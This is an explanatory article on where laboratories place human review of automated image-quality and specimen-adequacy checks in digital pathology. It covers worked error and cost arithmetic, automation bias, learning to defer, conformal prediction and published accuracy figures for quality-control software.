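# Human review of AI quality checks in pathology and other clinical work: where to place it and how reviewers respond

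## Quality checks on clinical specimens and the points where a person can review them

In a clinical laboratory, a quality check is a judgement on whether a specimen, or a digital image of it, is good enough for the test a doctor has ordered. Technicians, laboratory scientists and pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue and cells) have long made these checks by eye. Software now does some of this work, above all in digital pathology, where a scanner produces a high-resolution image of each entire glass slide, called a whole-slide image. Some programs detect blur or missing tissue in the scan, and others estimate how much tumour a biopsy contains. The software makes mistakes, so a laboratory that uses it must decide who checks its output and at what stage. That decision depends largely on what can go wrong with a specimen and what staff can still do about it at each stage.

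A biopsy for suspected lung cancer is a good example because a small amount of tissue has to serve several purposes. Most patients with non-small cell lung cancer, the more common of the two main types, are diagnosed when the disease is too advanced for surgery to cure. Doctors then often have only a needle sample, which they need for the diagnosis and usually for DNA testing as well, since several drugs work only against tumours with particular mutations. Laboratories increasingly do this testing with next-generation sequencing, which reads many genes at once.

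### From the needle to the report

A radiologist or chest physician passes a needle into the suspected tumour and withdraws thin cores of tissue. *Expert opinion on NSCLC small specimen biomarker testing*, a two-part review (Penault-Llorca, Kerr and colleagues, 2022), recommends at least two passes and suggests three to six to get as much tissue as possible. The needle may miss the tumour or hit a dead part of it. Some hospitals therefore use rapid on-site evaluation, in which a cytopathologist or a cytotechnologist (a scientist trained to read loose cells) stains a smear in the procedure room and looks for tumour cells while the patient is still there. If the smear shows no tumour, the operator can take another pass, which is easier than getting more tissue later. However, the service costs money and takes up scarce staff time. *Comparison of tissue acquisition techniques for Next-Generation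 Sequencing* (Bhamani, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large UK hospital that ran its sequencing pathway without it.

The cores then go into formalin, which preserves them. Lee, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary international expert consensus recommendations on tissue acquisition*, advise fixing them for 6 to 48 hours. If the tissue is only partly fixed, the alcohol in later processing can alter the proteins that some stains target. Fixing it for too long starts to break up the DNA, as do the harsh acids that laboratories sometimes use to soften bone samples. Nobody can reverse this damage, and it may not be visible under the microscope. A scientist may suspect it from the recorded fixation time, or may find out only when there is too little usable DNA.

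Next a technician sets the cores in paraffin wax and cuts sections about 4 micrometres thick. If a section folds or tears, the technician can usually see it and cut another. But recutting uses up tissue, because the technician has to trim the block's face flat again each time it goes back on the machine. Some laboratories therefore cut spares at the first session. At Amsterdam UMC, one of the hospitals in the review by Penault-Llorca and colleagues, technicians cut about twenty thin sections and a thicker ribbon for DNA in one session, then stain the first and last sections. If both contain tumour, the sections in between should too.

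Staining colours the nuclei and surrounding tissue so that a pathologist can read the section. A pale stain or an air bubble under the cover glass can spoil a slide, and the technician or pathologist who notices may have to ask for a fresh section. Each antibody stain that helps to classify the tumour can also use up tissue that sequencing might need, which is why Penault-Llorca and colleagues consider two markers enough for most cases.

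The scanner detects the tissue on the slide, focuses and captures the image. Dawson (2022), in *Digital pathology*, warns that the scanner may miss a small biopsy very close to the edge of the slide, and that some scanners capture only part of a faintly stained tissue. Areas of the image can also be blurred. A rescan often fixes these faults without using more tissue, and is most convenient while the slide is still in the scanner. Blood and bone marrow smears are harder to scan. Norouziani, Yakobov and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-slide imaging in hematopathology*, explain that smears vary in thickness, so at high magnification one focal plane leaves some cells out of focus, and the scanner may have to take images at several depths.

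The image quality check then establishes whether the scan is complete, in focus and free of artefacts that would prevent its use. Zarella and Rivera Alvarez (2022), in *High‐throughput whole‐slide scanning to enable large‐scale data repository building*, distinguish faults of the scan from faults of the slide, such as folds and bubbles. The distinction matters because rescanning a slide does not remove a fold in the section. Missing tissue is harder to spot, since a scan that leaves out one of three cores may look flawless on the screen. A reviewer will catch the gap only by comparing the scan with the glass slide or with an overview photograph of it.

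Once the image is usable, the pathologist judges whether the specimen contains cancer, what type it is, and whether there is enough of it to sequence. The last judgement is specimen adequacy, which means whether the sample contains enough of the right material for the test. It usually depends on the tumour cell percentage, the share of all cells in a chosen tissue area that are tumour cells. If the percentage is low, the pathologist can outline the area with the highest share of tumour cells and a technician scrapes only that area off the slide, which raises the percentage but leaves fewer cells. If the sample still falls short, someone can look for tumour deeper in the block or in a smear from the same procedure. Otherwise the patient needs a new biopsy, which not every patient can have.

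In the molecular laboratory, a scientist extracts the DNA and measures it. Some samples that looked adequate on the slide contain too little. The hospital that Bhamani and colleagues describe sent such samples for a single-gene test where possible. Other samples contain enough DNA but produce too little readable data when sequenced. If a sample yields too little material for the test, the laboratory reports "quantity not sufficient" (QNS). Once the block is also used up, the remaining options are a second biopsy or a blood test for tumour DNA.

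In the second part of their review, Penault-Llorca and colleagues ask for a final report that gives the tumour cell content and comments on any weakness in the sample, because they are concerned about false negatives. When a sample holds few tumour cells, "no mutation found" may mean only that very little tumour DNA was tested.

### Image quality and specimen adequacy

A biopsy can contain hardly any tumour even when its scan is sharp and complete, or be excellent even when the scan is blurred. Poor image quality can often be fixed with a few more minutes of scanning, but an inadequate sample can mean the patient needs another needle biopsy. The two problems overlap when the scanner misses a core, because anyone who estimates the tumour cell percentage from the image does so without that core.

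Adequacy also depends on the test. A pathologist may be able to classify a tumour from a sample that is too small for sequencing. Published thresholds for tumour-cell content differ even among sequencing tests. Penault-Llorca and colleagues give about 10% for next-generation sequencing and 20–30% for Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads one stretch of DNA at a time. Lee and colleagues, whose paper had writing support funded by AstraZeneca, give 20–30% for next-generation sequencing and add that some laboratories accept less. The laboratory in the UK study rejected only samples below 5%, the detection limit it had validated for its own test.

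Simple arithmetic shows why a specimen needs a minimum share of tumour cells. Suppose every tumour cell carries a mutation on one of its two copies of a gene, and normal cells carry none. If *p* is the share of tumour cells and the sequencer reads that position *N* times, the expected number of reads with the mutation is *N* × *p*/2. Penault-Llorca and colleagues regard 300 to 500 reads as generally adequate. With 10% tumour cells, that gives about 15 to 25 mutated reads. With 2% it gives 3 to 5, few enough for a laboratory to confuse them with sequencing errors. The calculation is only a guide, because a more sensitive test lowers the threshold and real tumour cells often don't have exactly two copies of the gene. The percentage of tumour cells is also a disputed estimate.

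Tumour cell percentage alone can't show whether a sample is adequate, because a tiny sample can be nearly pure tumour and still yield almost no DNA. For lung biopsies, *A Multicenter Investigation of Minimally Invasive Sample Processing and the Pre-Analytic Assessment* (2026) therefore calls for both more than 200 tumour cells per section and a tumour cell percentage above 10%, or above 5% if the laboratory has a more sensitive test.

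Other specimen types are judged by other measures. For a smear of cells from a fine needle, the measure may be the weight of DNA or RNA. Most sequencing platforms need at least about 10 nanograms, according to Penault-Llorca and colleagues, and reaching that amount takes three to four times as many formalin-fixed cells as alcohol-fixed ones. For a blood test, the criteria are volume and time, and a reviewer has nothing to inspect under a microscope. The same group has found 6 millilitres of blood to be enough, and with the usual collection tubes the laboratory should ideally spin the sample within three hours, before the loose DNA degrades.

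### Where a person can review the software

An automated check either flags an item as possibly unfit or passes it to the next step. A false pass lets an unfit item through, and a false hold stops a fit one. In a referral, the system sends the case to a person, either because the check flagged it or because the system is uncertain.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology*, describe software that runs before the pathologist sees a case, software that the pathologist uses after reviewing it, and software that works in the background all the time. A laboratory has rather more choices about where to put the person:

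- Every case, before the software runs. The reviewer judges the slide without having seen any output, and the laboratory can compare the two judgements afterwards.
- Every case, after the software has run. The reviewer opens each case with the output already on the screen, for example "30% tumour cells, adequate".
- Flagged cases only. Passes go straight on, so the reviewer meets the false holds and never the false passes.
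- Uncertain cases only. With a cut-off of 20% tumour cells, the system might refer every estimate between 15% and 25% and leave the rest to run automatically. A confident mistake then reaches nobody.
- A random sample of passes, or audit sample. This rescues few individual specimens. Its use is to estimate how often false passes occur.
- Final sign-off alone. The pathologist signs the report, and nobody has checked the automated judgement separately before that. Much of the tissue may be gone by then.

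A laboratory can combine several of these. In the workflow that Zarella and Rivera Alvarez propose for scanning, the scanner's software checks each image and automatically rescans if the image fails. A second program then sends doubtful images to a person, who also reviews a small number of images that passed. They recommend mixing the passed images at random into the reviewer's ordinary work, because a reviewer who knows that an image has passed is likely to judge it good. Every arrangement takes staff time and misses some errors, and a laboratory can work out much of this in advance.

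A false hold goes to a person, who can review the specimen and release it. If nobody reviews it, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Someone may notice a false pass when a pathologist opens a blurred image or a scientist measures too little DNA, but it may also go undetected. For example, a sample with too few tumour cells can go through sequencing without any technical failure and give a negative result, and the patient then misses a drug that might have worked.

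The choice of reviewer depends on the fault being checked. A scanning technician can judge blur and missing tissue, and Zarella and Rivera Alvarez see advantages in giving the job to a specially trained technician who did not make the scan and may work at another site. A laboratory scientist reviews DNA quantity and sequencing data. Telling tumour cells from inflamed or otherwise altered normal cells takes training in how cells look. Penault-Llorca and colleagues hold the pathologist responsible for making sure that the cells used for DNA include an adequate proportion of tumour cells, at least for samples of loose cells.

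### Accepting, rejecting and deferring

Once a reviewer has seen the output, three things can happen to it. Accepting means letting it stand after forming a view of one's own: the program gives 30% tumour cells, the pathologist studies the slide, arrives at about the same figure and keeps it. Rejecting means replacing it. The pathologist sees that the program has counted immune cells as tumour and enters 10%. Deferring means adopting the system's judgement in place of one's own, as when a pathologist who would have said 15% sees 30% on the screen, supposes that the program counts better, and signs 30%. (Some machine-learning papers use "deferral" for the opposite movement, in which the system hands a case to a person.)

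Accepting and deferring look identical in the laboratory's records because both leave 30% in the file. The laboratory can tell them apart only if someone recorded the reviewer's own judgement before the output appeared. If the program counts better than the pathologist, deferring to its 30% improves the report.

Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, including when the advice is wrong. For example, a technician who has confirmed several hundred correct passes in a week might confirm the next one without noticing that the scan is missing a core. The overview photograph, one click away, would have shown the error.

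Laboratories can easily count the override rate, the share of automated judgements that reviewers change, but they can't use it to judge quality without comparing it with the system's error rate. Suppose reviewers reverse 4 of 100 automated judgements, whether flags or passes. If the software got exactly those four wrong, the review was perfect. If it got twenty wrong, reviewers missed at least sixteen errors. If it got none wrong, reviewers introduced four errors.

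## Calculating what each placement of human review catches and costs

Suppose a laboratory handles 10,000 specimens a year, and 500 of them (5%) are inadequate. Its software flags 90% of the inadequate specimens and wrongly flags 5% of the adequate ones. These rates and the reviewers' error rates below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a laboratory would need to substitute its own.

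The software flags 925 specimens, of which 450 are inadequate and 475 are adequate. So more than half of the flags are wrong, even though the software judges almost 95% of all specimens correctly. This happens because adequate specimens outnumber inadequate ones nineteen to one. The other 9,075 specimens pass, and 50 of them, about one in 180, are false passes.

### What reviewers catch in each position

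We assume that reviewers who open flagged specimens clear 10% of the true flags and 90% of the false ones. We also assume that reviewers who open passed specimens never reject an adequate one, and that they catch 80% of the false passes if they judge independently of the software and 20% if they tend to defer to it.

| What people review | Reviews | False passes left | False holds left |
|---|---|---|---|
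| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 475 |
| Flags only | 925 | 95 | 48 |
| Flags and the least certain 10% of passes | 1,833 | 71 | 48 |
| All cases, judging independently | 10,000 | 55 | 48 |
| All cases, deferring on passes | 10,000 | 85 | 48 |

Reviewers who see only the flagged specimens release about 427 of the 475 that the software wrongly stopped, but also 45 that it rightly stopped. This raises the number of inadequate specimens going forward from the 50 that the software passed and nobody reviewed to 95. Reviewing only flagged specimens can reduce false holds, but it can't catch false passes and may add to them.

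The laboratory avoids about 9.5 false holds for every false pass it adds. If a false pass does more than about 9.5 times as much harm as a false hold, the laboratory would do better to uphold every flag, even if reviews cost nothing.

Suppose a flagged specimen goes forward only if two reviewers clear it, each with the error rates above and each making mistakes independently. They would wrongly release 4 or 5 inadequate specimens instead of 45. The total would be about 55 false passes, as many as when independent reviewers open all 10,000 cases, but with only about 1,400 reviews. False holds would rise from 48 to about 90, and real reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

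Reviewing every pass takes a lot of work for each error it catches. Independent reviewers open 9,075 passes to find 40 false ones, or about 227 passes for each. Deferring reviewers find only 10, or about 908 passes for each. If deferring reviewers also upheld every flag, they would add no false passes, but all 475 false holds would remain.

Reviewing the least certain 10% of passes looks far more efficient, at about 38 reviews for each false pass caught. That figure is based on the assumption that those 908 passes contain 30 of the 50 false ones. If the false passes were spread evenly, those 908 would contain about 5, and the reviewers would catch 4.

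### What an audit sample can measure

A 5% audit randomly samples 454 of the 9,075 passes. The sample contains 2.5 false passes on average, so a reviewer who detects 80% of them catches two specimens a year, which is almost no protection for patients.

The sample also gives only a rough measure of the false-pass rate. Each of the 50 false passes has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of missing all of them is about 0.95 to the power of 50, or 8%. A laboratory that finds no false passes in a sample of 454 can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.66%, which still allows for 60 false passes in the year.

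One year's audit also can't reliably show that the software has got worse. If the number of false passes doubled to 100, the sample would still contain two or fewer of them about 12% of the time. If the number stayed at 50, the sample would contain five or more about 10% of the time. The laboratory needs a larger sample or several years of results.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false pass. An auditor who catches only 20% of them has about a 60% chance of finding none, and the laboratory may then believe its software is nearly perfect. This is another reason to mix unmarked passes into a reviewer's ordinary work, as Zarella and Rivera Alvarez recommend.

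### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost plus the harm it is likely to cause. In symbols, the laboratory should review a case if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *o* × *M*

Here *p* is the chance that the software's label is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer then corrects it, and *L* is the loss that the correction avoids. The cost of the review is *c*, the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct label is *o*, and the loss from overturning it is *M*.

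Minutes of staff time provide a common unit for comparing a rescan with a repeat biopsy. Suppose the software flags a scan as blurred and a reviewer takes 1 minute to check it. At the error rates in the worked example, about 51% of flags are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 90% of those. If an automatic rescan takes 2 minutes, the review saves an expected 0.51 × 0.9 × 2, or about 0.9 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes. The reviewer may also clear a scan that really is blurred, and if a pathologist then loses 10 minutes, this adds an expected 0.5 minutes. The laboratory should therefore rescan without review.

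Checking passed scans for blur makes even less sense. With *p* at 0.55%, *d* at 80% and *L* at 10 minutes, a one-minute review saves about 0.04 minutes on average. *L* is much larger when a scan leaves out a core, because somebody may judge the whole biopsy without it.

Suppose the software flags a biopsy as inadequate, and the patient will need another one unless a reviewer releases it. If we count the staff time and the burden on the patient as 600 minutes, and the harm of a wrong release as the same, the review saves about 277 minutes on average and loses about 30. The saving would exceed the loss with almost any plausible figures.

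The case for reviewing passed biopsies is less clear. If a false pass also loses 600 minutes, an independent reviewer saves about 2.6 minutes per case for 1 minute of work. A deferring reviewer saves only about 0.7 minutes, so the review is not worth doing. These figures assume that reviewers never reject an adequate biopsy. If an independent reviewer rejects more than about one in 360 adequate biopsies, and each rejection leads to an unnecessary biopsy, the reviews do more harm than good.

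*L* also shrinks as the specimen moves through the laboratory and its tissue runs out, so the same review is worth more at an early stage.

### Why reviewers miss false passes

Laboratories can estimate most of these quantities from their records, but *d* depends on how people behave when they monitor a machine. Engineers and psychologists studied such behaviour long before pathology had software to monitor. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The machine may do more or less of the work at each stage.

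A scanner acquires an image of a biopsy, and a program analyses it and estimates that 30% of the cells are tumour cells. The program may then choose an action by labelling the sample adequate, and may also carry it out by ordering the DNA test. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and they judge a design partly by its effects on workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill. A pathologist who used to estimate the percentage and now confirms a label has a different job, and may do it less well.

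Lecture slides from NASA build on this model, arguing that more automation brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it fails. The slides link poor handling of failures to a loss of awareness of the situation, and propose making the system's workings more visible. If the same applies to adequacy checks, a program that marks the cells it counted as tumour should give the reviewer a better chance of catching its errors than one that displays only "adequate".

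A heavy workload can also lower *d*. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A technician who confirms passes while loading the next rack of slides is in that position. A laboratory that measures *d* in a quiet trial should expect a lower value once it adds thousands of reviews to a busy day.

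The form of the software's output may also matter. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency, and study what happens when either error first occurs after a long run of correct performance. A false flag is incorrect advice. A false pass is missing advice if the software shows no warning, but incorrect advice if the screen displays "adequate".

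Reviewers tend to miss rare things even when they have no software to rely on. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

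Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory session differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But motivation is unlikely to explain why the radiologists did worse in the clinic, since they believed they were reading real patients' mammograms there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites similar evidence from an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. False passes in the worked example are even rarer, at 0.55% of passes.

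More time with the image may not solve this. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. People also miss rare targets in images that stay on the screen. Evans and colleagues cite earlier work that explains this by a change in the reader's threshold when targets are rare, so that people stop searching sooner and are less willing to call a doubtful image positive.

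A laboratory could insert known bad specimens into the queue so that reviewers see failures more often. Evans and colleagues suggest their method could serve as a routine audit, because the laboratory knows the right answer for each inserted case. Inserting cases may be less useful for improving the reviewing. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted cases did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening, in which two people read each case.

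The reviewer and the software may also make mistakes on the same specimens. Suppose a pathologist recognises 90% of inadequate specimens overall. The pathologist would catch about 45 of the software's 50 false passes if the two made mistakes independently. But the software was trained on pathologists' judgements, so many of the specimens it wrongly passed may look adequate to a pathologist too. So *d* could be as low as 20% even if the reviewer never sees the software's output. Hiding the output would then make no difference, and the laboratory would need different evidence, such as the glass slide when the scan has missed a core, or a DNA measurement when the cell count is doubtful.

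Different programs can also share weaknesses. In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) built a program that finds the tissue on a scanned slide and tried adding votes from six other tissue detectors. The failure rate was 19.5% with the votes and 18.6% without them. On the stained slides where their program did worst, all the detectors they compared usually failed too. They did not test why the votes didn't help, but detectors that fail on the same pale tissue would produce this result.

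### Referring the uncertain cases

Reviewers would catch more errors for the same effort if they reviewed the passes most likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the software decides the cases it is confident about and refers (or "rejects") the rest. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits Chow's 1970 paper with studying the trade-off between errors and rejections.

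Two numbers describe how well a system refers cases for human review. Coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv formalised the curve relating the two for deep neural networks in 2017. In the worked example, referring 10% of the passes lowers their coverage to 90% and reduces the error rate among the rest from 0.55% to about 0.24%.

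Software is often less confident when it is wrong, which this approach requires. In *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, researchers set aside the 20% of patients about whom a model was least certain. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) was 85% on the remaining patients and 51%, which is close to guessing, on the uncertain ones.

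But a laboratory can't tell from the software's uncertainty whether a person would do better. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, makes this point about selective prediction in general. Learning to defer tries to solve this by also estimating the expert's accuracy. In the standard form that Mou and colleagues set out, the system refers a case if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the software's. Suppose the software rates a smear as adequate with 70% confidence. The system should keep the case if pathologists are right about 60% of such smears, but refer it if they are right about 90%.

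This is a special case of the review rule. If reviews cost nothing and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the rule reduces to *p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *o*, which holds exactly when the reviewer is more likely than the software to be right.

Learning to defer therefore needs a good estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, which may change. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly identified about 83% of the mammograms without cancer in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. In the review rule, that is a rise in *o* within a few hours. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts its referrals. It beat the standard version in their tests, but those tests used simulated experts.

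*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used readings by real radiologists instead. Its main dataset had 324 chest X-rays, which up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The software alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with assistance 92.3%. Standard learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the software alone.

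Sun and colleagues then also let the system choose whether a radiologist would see the AI's advice when it referred a case. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with about 38% of cases going to a radiologist. The system achieved this using only the type of abnormality in question, and adding the image did not improve the result. A laboratory might similarly refer cases by specimen type if its software does badly on, say, bone biopsies. The result is tentative because the dataset is small and the researchers had to pool the radiologists into a single average reader. In two larger datasets, standard learning to defer did beat both the software and the readers, but the AI's predictions and the assisted readings in those datasets were simulated.

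### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Selective prediction needs a cut-off, but a model that reports 95% confidence may not be right 95% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using cases with known answers. Suppose the possible answers are "benign" and "cancer". The laboratory runs the software on a calibration set of slides and records a misfit score for each slide's correct answer, such as one minus the probability the software gave that answer. For a new slide, the method calculates this score for each possible answer and finds the share of calibration slides with a higher score. At a confidence level of 99.9%, it keeps every answer for which that share is above 0.1%.

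If only one answer remains, the software can report it. If both or neither remain, the slide goes to a pathologist. The mathematics guarantees that, at least 99.9% of the time, the right answer is among those kept, as long as the new slides come from the same population as the calibration slides.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues tested the referral of uncertain cases to a pathologist in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022). On 794 prostate biopsies from the laboratory and scanners that had supplied the training data, the software alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction, it made one error and referred 175 biopsies (22%), or about 13 referrals per error avoided, provided the pathologist reads the referred biopsies correctly.

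They also tested 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as harmless changes that resemble cancer. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system referred 143 biopsies, or 80%. This high referral rate was appropriate because the system had been trained on few or no examples of such tissue. A laboratory that receives many such specimens would save little work.

These were diagnoses of cancer. Tommasino and Rinaldi study a closer parallel, a program that finds the tissue on a slide, which is part of an image quality check. They count a slide as failed if, for example, the program misses more than 2% of the tissue or most of a fragment of at least 0.1 square millimetres. They calibrate a risk score to decide which slides to send to a person. With a target of at most 10% unnoticed failures, the score referred 31% of slides and caught 62% of the failed ones. With a target of 5%, it referred 71% of slides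 and caught 95% of the failed ones.

The worked example assumed that the least certain 10% of passes contain 60% of the false ones. If a laboratory had to review 31% of passes to find that share, as in Tommasino and Rinaldi's study, it would review about 2,850 instead of 908. The comparison is rough because their program failed on almost a fifth of cases, far more often than the software in the example. Their thresholds for a failed slide also haven't been clinically validated.

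Their guarantee limits the share of all cases that contain an unnoticed failure, not the failure rate among the cases that the system accepts. At the 10% target, 10.4% of the cases it accepted without a flag had failed. A technician who takes "10% target" to mean that at least 90% of accepted slides are good would be slightly wrong here, and could be further off elsewhere.

### When the software is confident and wrong

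Referral by uncertainty can't catch errors in predictions that the software rates as confident. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a model that misclassified 34 of 1,000 scans. The system withheld the 18 predictions that looked least reliable, and 12 of those were wrong, so reviewing them would have been worthwhile. But it issued the other 22 errors as confident predictions.

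A laboratory can lower its threshold and refer more cases, but with diminishing returns. In the worked example, the 90% of passes with the highest confidence include 20 false passes among about 8,170, so a reviewer would have to open more than 400, on average, to find each one.

Confident mistakes become more common when the images change, for example after a laboratory buys a new scanner. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on endoscopy images. When the test images resembled the training images, the most confident quarter of its predictions were all correct. When the resolution differed, the model labelled 39% of the abnormal cases in its most confident quarter as normal. The paper still concludes that the method reliably identifies normal cases. That conclusion would be too generous for a quality check, because labelling an abnormal case as normal corresponds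 to a false pass.

Olsson and colleagues found that their guarantee also failed when they trained the software on images from one scanner and tested it on another. The error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit at every confidence level. However, a statistical comparison with the calibration data could reveal the problem after 49 biopsies when only the scanner had changed, and after 10 or 12 when the laboratory had changed as well.

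Using several models may help identify errors. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) describes models trained on one collection of lymph-node slides and tested on another. On the second collection, a single model's uncertainty was not always enough to identify errors, but the combined uncertainty of several models still identified likely ones. This can only work where the models make different mistakes.

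A random audit, by contrast, is as likely to select a confident mistake as any other mistake. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) uses random audits to keep correcting the threshold of a program that labels the types of cells on a slide. The mix of cells changes as the program moves across the tissue. An expert reviews a random 10% of each batch of cells, and if the program has made too many mistakes, the method tightens the threshold for the next batch. This limits errors over the long run without assuming that new cells resemble earlier ones.

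In Zhang and colleagues' tests on pancreas, lung and ovary slides, the error rate stayed below the 10% target while up to 70% of cells were labeled automatically, without expert review. They count errors as a share of all cells, so if 70% are labeled automatically, a 10% limit could allow about 14% of those labels to be wrong. That may be tolerable for individual cells but not for whole biopsies.

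Reviewing specimens also gives the software much less feedback than reviewing cells. One of the study's pancreas slides had more than 100,000 cells in 206 batches, so the expert would review roughly 50 cells per batch. In the worked example, a 10% audit of specimens would find about five false passes a year, and software that learned from those alone would adjust very slowly to a new scanner.

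## How accurate automated checks are when measured against experts

The worked example assumed that software misses 10% of inadequate specimens and wrongly flags 5% of adequate ones. To measure the real rates, researchers run a program on slides that experts have already judged and count the disagreements. This gives a fair estimate of the software's errors only if the slides resemble ordinary ones and the experts are right. Experts often disagree with each other about tumour cell percentage.

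### From a scanned slide to a flag

Most programs that check image quality first find the tissue, since much of a slide is bare glass. A common method measures how colourful each pixel is and picks the cut-off that best separates pale pixels from coloured ones. It can mistake fat and lung tissue for glass, because both contain large clear spaces.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, measured how missing tissue at the detection step affects later artefact detection. Their artefact detector learns what normal tissue looks like from clean images and flags anything that looks different. When tissue was detected by colour, the clean images included too little fat and lung tissue, and the detector wrongly flagged 10.2% of the tissue on clean slides. A better tissue detection method cut that to 1.6%, but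 the test had only four clean slides. On slides from other centres, the reduction was about 20% and statistically uncertain.

A whole-slide image is too large to process in one go, so the program next divides the tissue into small square tiles and looks for faults in each. HistoQC, a free program introduced in 2019, does this with classical image analysis. According to *SliDL*, a paper on a similar toolbox, users build a custom pipeline from HistoQC's modules. *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* used HistoQC to calculate 90 measurements for each slide and to compare the slide's colours with reference images supplied with the program. Dawson describes the first version as more of a prototype, held back by its complex configuration.

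With such a program, somebody has to decide in advance which measurements indicate a fault. Haghighat, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, instead built PathProfiler, in which a neural network learns the signs of a fault from tiles that pathologists have labelled. They compared it with classifiers they built from HistoQC's measurements. Those classifiers misclassified dirt and calcium deposits as blur, because all three make an image look smooth. A laboratory that relied on this result would rescan slides that rescanning can't fix. The classifiers also missed folds that were no darker than the surrounding tissue.

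PathProfiler then combines its tile labels into scores for the whole slide. For each tile, the network estimates whether the tile is usable and whether it shows blur, poor staining, a fold or something else. The program maps these estimates across the slide, takes the mean and variance of each map, and puts them into a linear formula. This gives the slide a usability score from 0 to 1 and scores from 0 to 10 for focus and staining.

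A cut-off turns the score into a flag or a pass. PathProfiler treats a focus or staining score of 4 or less as poor. Haghighat and colleagues warn that a slight shift in the usability scores would change many verdicts, and suggest treating an "unusable" verdict as a request for manual review.

Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024) developed GrandQC, which labels individual pixels instead of whole tiles. One network finds the tissue at very low magnification, and a second marks folds, bubbles, blur, pen marks and dark spots within it. The output is a map of artefacts, so the laboratory has to decide how much affected area is too much.

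Programs that assess specimen adequacy work similarly but label cells. They find each nucleus in the chosen area, classify it as tumour or not, and compare the percentage of tumour cells with the test's cut-off.

Norouziani and colleagues suggest running these checks on the scanner's low-resolution preview, before the full scan, which would save scanning time and storage on unusable specimens. They add that such checks still need validation for blood and bone marrow.

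### Matching the experts' outlines

Researchers usually score pixel labels with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the program and the expert both marked, divided by the sum of their two marked areas. A perfect match scores 1. If each marks 10 square millimetres of folds and 7 of those overlap, the score is 0.7.

GrandQC scored between 0.919 and 0.938 for tissue without artefacts, depending on the magnification. Weng and colleagues tested it on 318 slides from a single department, where a technician had created artefacts on purpose, and this affected the results. For example, the technician used synthetic threads to imitate foreign bodies, and the program labelled about a quarter of the area in that category as air bubbles or slide edges. That error is rare on real slides, but the program makes others on them, such as labelling the dark pigment in some melanomas as air bubbles.

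Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) reported much lower scores in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*. They had experts outline artefacts on slides from 32 cancer and tissue categories and trained a new program on some of those slides. On slides it had not seen, the program scored 0.41 to 0.46 for artefacts, and GrandQC's scores were lower by 0.24 to 0.29. The comparison favours the new program because it learned from outlines drawn under the same rules as the test. Even so, a laboratory can't expect a published Dice score to hold for its own slides.

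Inaccurate outlines may not matter much if the laboratory only needs to decide whether to keep a tile. Parreño Centeno and colleagues kept a tile if artefacts covered at most 1% of it and tissue covered at least half. Under this rule, the program's outlines and the experts' outlines led to the same decision for 89% to 94% of tiles. The program may draw the edge of a large fold badly and still find enough of the fold to reject the tile.

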